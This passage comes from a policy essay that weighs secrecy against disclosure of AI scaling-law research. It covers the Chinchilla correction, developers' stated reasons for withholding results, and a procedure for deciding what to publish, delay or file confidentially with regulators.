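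If the Chinchilla result had been withheld, rivals could have found it with little compute. Porian and colleagues later explained why it disagreed with the earlier Kaplan scaling law using half a per cent of Chinchilla's training compute, so the hard part was suspecting that the old advice was wrong. Rivals also had another reason to try smaller models, because they cost less to run. But any rival that found the answer could have kept it quiet. A reasonable guess is that the old advice would have lasted one or two more years, though nobody can test this.

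Staff who leave also take secrets with them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Suppose that 50 people know a result and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a year (both figures invented). If 60 per cent of leavers join those three rivals, the chance that at least one of the 50 joins a rival within six months is nearly 80 per cent. Confidentiality agreements may stop leavers from taking documents, but they can easily remember a result as simple as "train a smaller model on more text".

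A single secret of this kind might therefore delay rivals by several months, until they find it or hear of it. Withholding many results could have a larger effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute takes about 2.6 years to grow by a factor of 1,000. If secrecy slowed algorithmic progress by a quarter, that growth would take about three and a half months longer. The delay could matter if governments or safety researchers used the time, but it is modest given that it would require withholding results from the whole field.

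### The argument for disclosure

The opposing argument can also be set out in four premises:

1. Oversight, forecasting and public consent depend on knowing what returns developers get from scale.
2. The evidence has to be open to checking by people other than the developer.
3. Errors persist when no one outside can look.
4. The benefits of disclosure outweigh the help it gives to rivals.

Different audiences need different evidence. A regulator that might relax a developer's duties because of a scaling forecast needs to see the runs behind it. Timeline forecasters may gain less from more precise scaling parameters, because uncertainty about those parameters made up only about 3 per cent of the total in the Direct Approach's illustrative breakdown. Citizens can hardly consent to a risk that developers hide from them, but few would read a table of losses. They need a plain statement of what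 the next model will probably be able to do and a good reason to believe it.

An independent auditor could provide that reason without publishing the data. But a developer or regulator has to choose the auditor, and may choose one who shares its blind spots. Publication opens the data to people nobody would have thought to appoint, and it also spreads expertise. Jack Clark of Anthropic warned in 2024 that, without large public investment in computing power, a few organisations would hold insights they could not easily publish (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*).

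DeepMind's fitting error is a partial test of the claim that errors persist when no one can check the data. The faulty formula went uncorrected from March 2022 to April 2024, and outsiders needed the unpublished losses to expose it. But the implausibly narrow confidence interval was published from the start, so access doesn't ensure that anyone checks.

The error also did little practical harm. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter survived the correction. The re-fit implies that a developer using the faulty formula at Gopher's budget would have wasted about 12 per cent of its compute, or 21 per cent with the rounded values, but its model would have been smaller and cheaper to run. The error affected forecasters more, because it could move their predicted dates by years, but nobody has pointed to a damaging decision that relied on it.

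OpenAI's mistaken advice of 2020 was more expensive and lasted about as long. Only new training runs could expose the error. Researchers need the developer's training settings to do such runs quickly, but those settings are also what rivals most want. The arguments for secrecy and disclosure therefore conflict directly over advice on how to divide compute, because the correction that removed the error also made rivals more efficient. They conflict much less over a record of forecasting errors.

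### What developers have said

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety for leaving out technical details, without saying which reason applied to which omission. It planned to share more details with outside parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, gave a safety reason for secrecy. He called the company's earlier openness "wrong" because sufficiently advanced AI would be extremely powerful, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

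Google's reasons have been more openly commercial. Fox Business also described a 2023 policy, first reported by the Washington Post, under which Google released AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. According to Nolan, the six-month embargo reported in 2025 was also meant to keep competitors from benefiting. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

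In 2023, Anthropic gave a safety reason for generally not publishing research that improves capabilities, including ways to make language models more efficient: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The Chinchilla result would fall under that policy. On the same page, Anthropic used scaling laws to argue that AI would probably continue to improve rapidly, so it was asking readers to accept a forecast while its policy was to withhold newer results of the same kind.

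In the 2026 Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called details of the advance behind the model "research-sensitive", which could mean dangerous, valuable or both. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is clearer about what the company may remove from public risk reports. It lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as separate grounds for removal, and puts training methods under intellectual property. The list isn't exhaustive, and a recipe could qualify on more than one ground, but this classification suggests that Anthropic would treat an unpublished scaling recipe at least partly as a trade secret.

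The policy also commits Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable, but a full review is required only when the public report on a highly capable model omits information important to judging the risk. If a scaling ladder was never in the report, Anthropic would have no redaction to explain. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

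### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A developer can sincerely hold both reasons, and both favour withholding results, so the reason it gives is weak evidence of its motives. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. How the developer handles different results is better evidence.

How a developer handles evidence of falling returns is a useful test of its motives for withholding results. A developer that wants to avoid speeding up its rivals should be fairly willing to publish such evidence, because it discourages them from spending more on larger runs, while one worried about investors would rather hide it. The test is imperfect because knowing which method has stalled can steer a rival towards a better one.

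The timing of publication can also help show whether a developer withholds research for safety or commercial reasons. A danger to the public doesn't end when a company launches a product, so a policy of publishing research once the company has used it looks commercial. Fear of helping rivals is a poor reason to refuse to share research with a regulator that can keep it confidential. A developer that still refuses may doubt the regulator's security, or it may not want anyone to check its claims.

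A decision is better evidence of a developer's concern about safety if it costs the developer money. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave up sales by doing so. Keeping a training recipe secret protects sales, so the restriction on Mythos Preview is weak evidence of Anthropic's reasons for that secrecy.

### Options between publication and secrecy

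| Option | What rivals learn | What overseers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The recipe and how to divide compute | Enough to repeat the fit, and to retrain the small models |
| Confidential filing | Nothing, unless it leaks | A regulator or auditor sees the evidence; everyone else sees a verdict |
| Delayed release | A recipe that may be out of date | Enough to repeat the fit, but perhaps too late for decisions about the current model |
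| Forecast errors without recipes | How predictable the developer's runs are | How reliable its forecasts are, provided it reports all of them |
| Exponents without data | How to divide extra compute, or what returns to expect | A claim they can't check |

Releasing exponents without data is usually the worst option. In 2022, a rival that learned only that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.50 would have known that the 2020 advice on model size was wrong, and could have found the missing constant with a few small runs. A regulator could not have told from the exponent alone whether it was right.

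Publishing forecast errors tells rivals much less. OpenAI showed that this is practical when it published its GPT-4 loss forecast on a chart that hid the model's compute. For the published errors to be useful, a developer would have to report every registered forecast, how far it extrapolated, and the size of its error, measured in compute. Rivals would learn that the developer's runs are predictable, which most of them already assume.

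Delayed release works best when recipes change quickly. Frontier compute grows about 2.2-fold in six months and fivefold in a year. After a delay of that length, a developer may have replaced its recipe, but its forecasting record is still informative. The developer should set the release date in advance, because a promise to publish when the information is "no longer sensitive" may never take effect.

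Confidential filing suits decisions that can't wait, but forecasters then have to rely on someone else's judgment of the evidence. A developer can combine the options by filing its runs confidentially before release, publishing its forecast errors with the model, and publishing the runs a year later.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Separate the result into parts: the rule for dividing compute, the training settings, the returns to scale, the number of runs, and the forecasts with their errors.
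2. Estimate how much compute each part would save a rival. At fivefold annual growth, needing s times less compute is worth 12 × ln(s)/ln(5) months. A factor of 1.1 is worth less than a month, and a factor of 2 about five.
3. Estimate how soon rivals would learn it anyway from their own experiments, open projects or new staff. Secrecy beyond that date gains nothing.
4. Name the decision that needs the evidence, and the smallest group that could check it properly.
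5. Publish parts that would save rivals less than about a month, with their data. If a part would save them more, file it in confidence when a regulator needs it now, and publish it after a fixed delay when forecasters need it. Publish the number of forecasts and their errors in every case.
6. Record a separate reason and an expiry date for each part withheld, and ask someone with no stake in the company to review them.

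The one-month limit is a judgement, and someone who doubts that faster progress raises risk would set it higher.

The procedure favours delaying the Chinchilla paper, which DeepMind published in March 2022. The paper's advice saved rivals at least five months, and no regulator urgently needed it because no law yet used a compute threshold for AI models. Forecasters needed the losses from individual training runs, which a delayed release could have included. DeepMind instead published the advice immediately and withheld those losses, which would have let readers find the error in its formula. Someone who favoured immediate openness would have published the losses as well.
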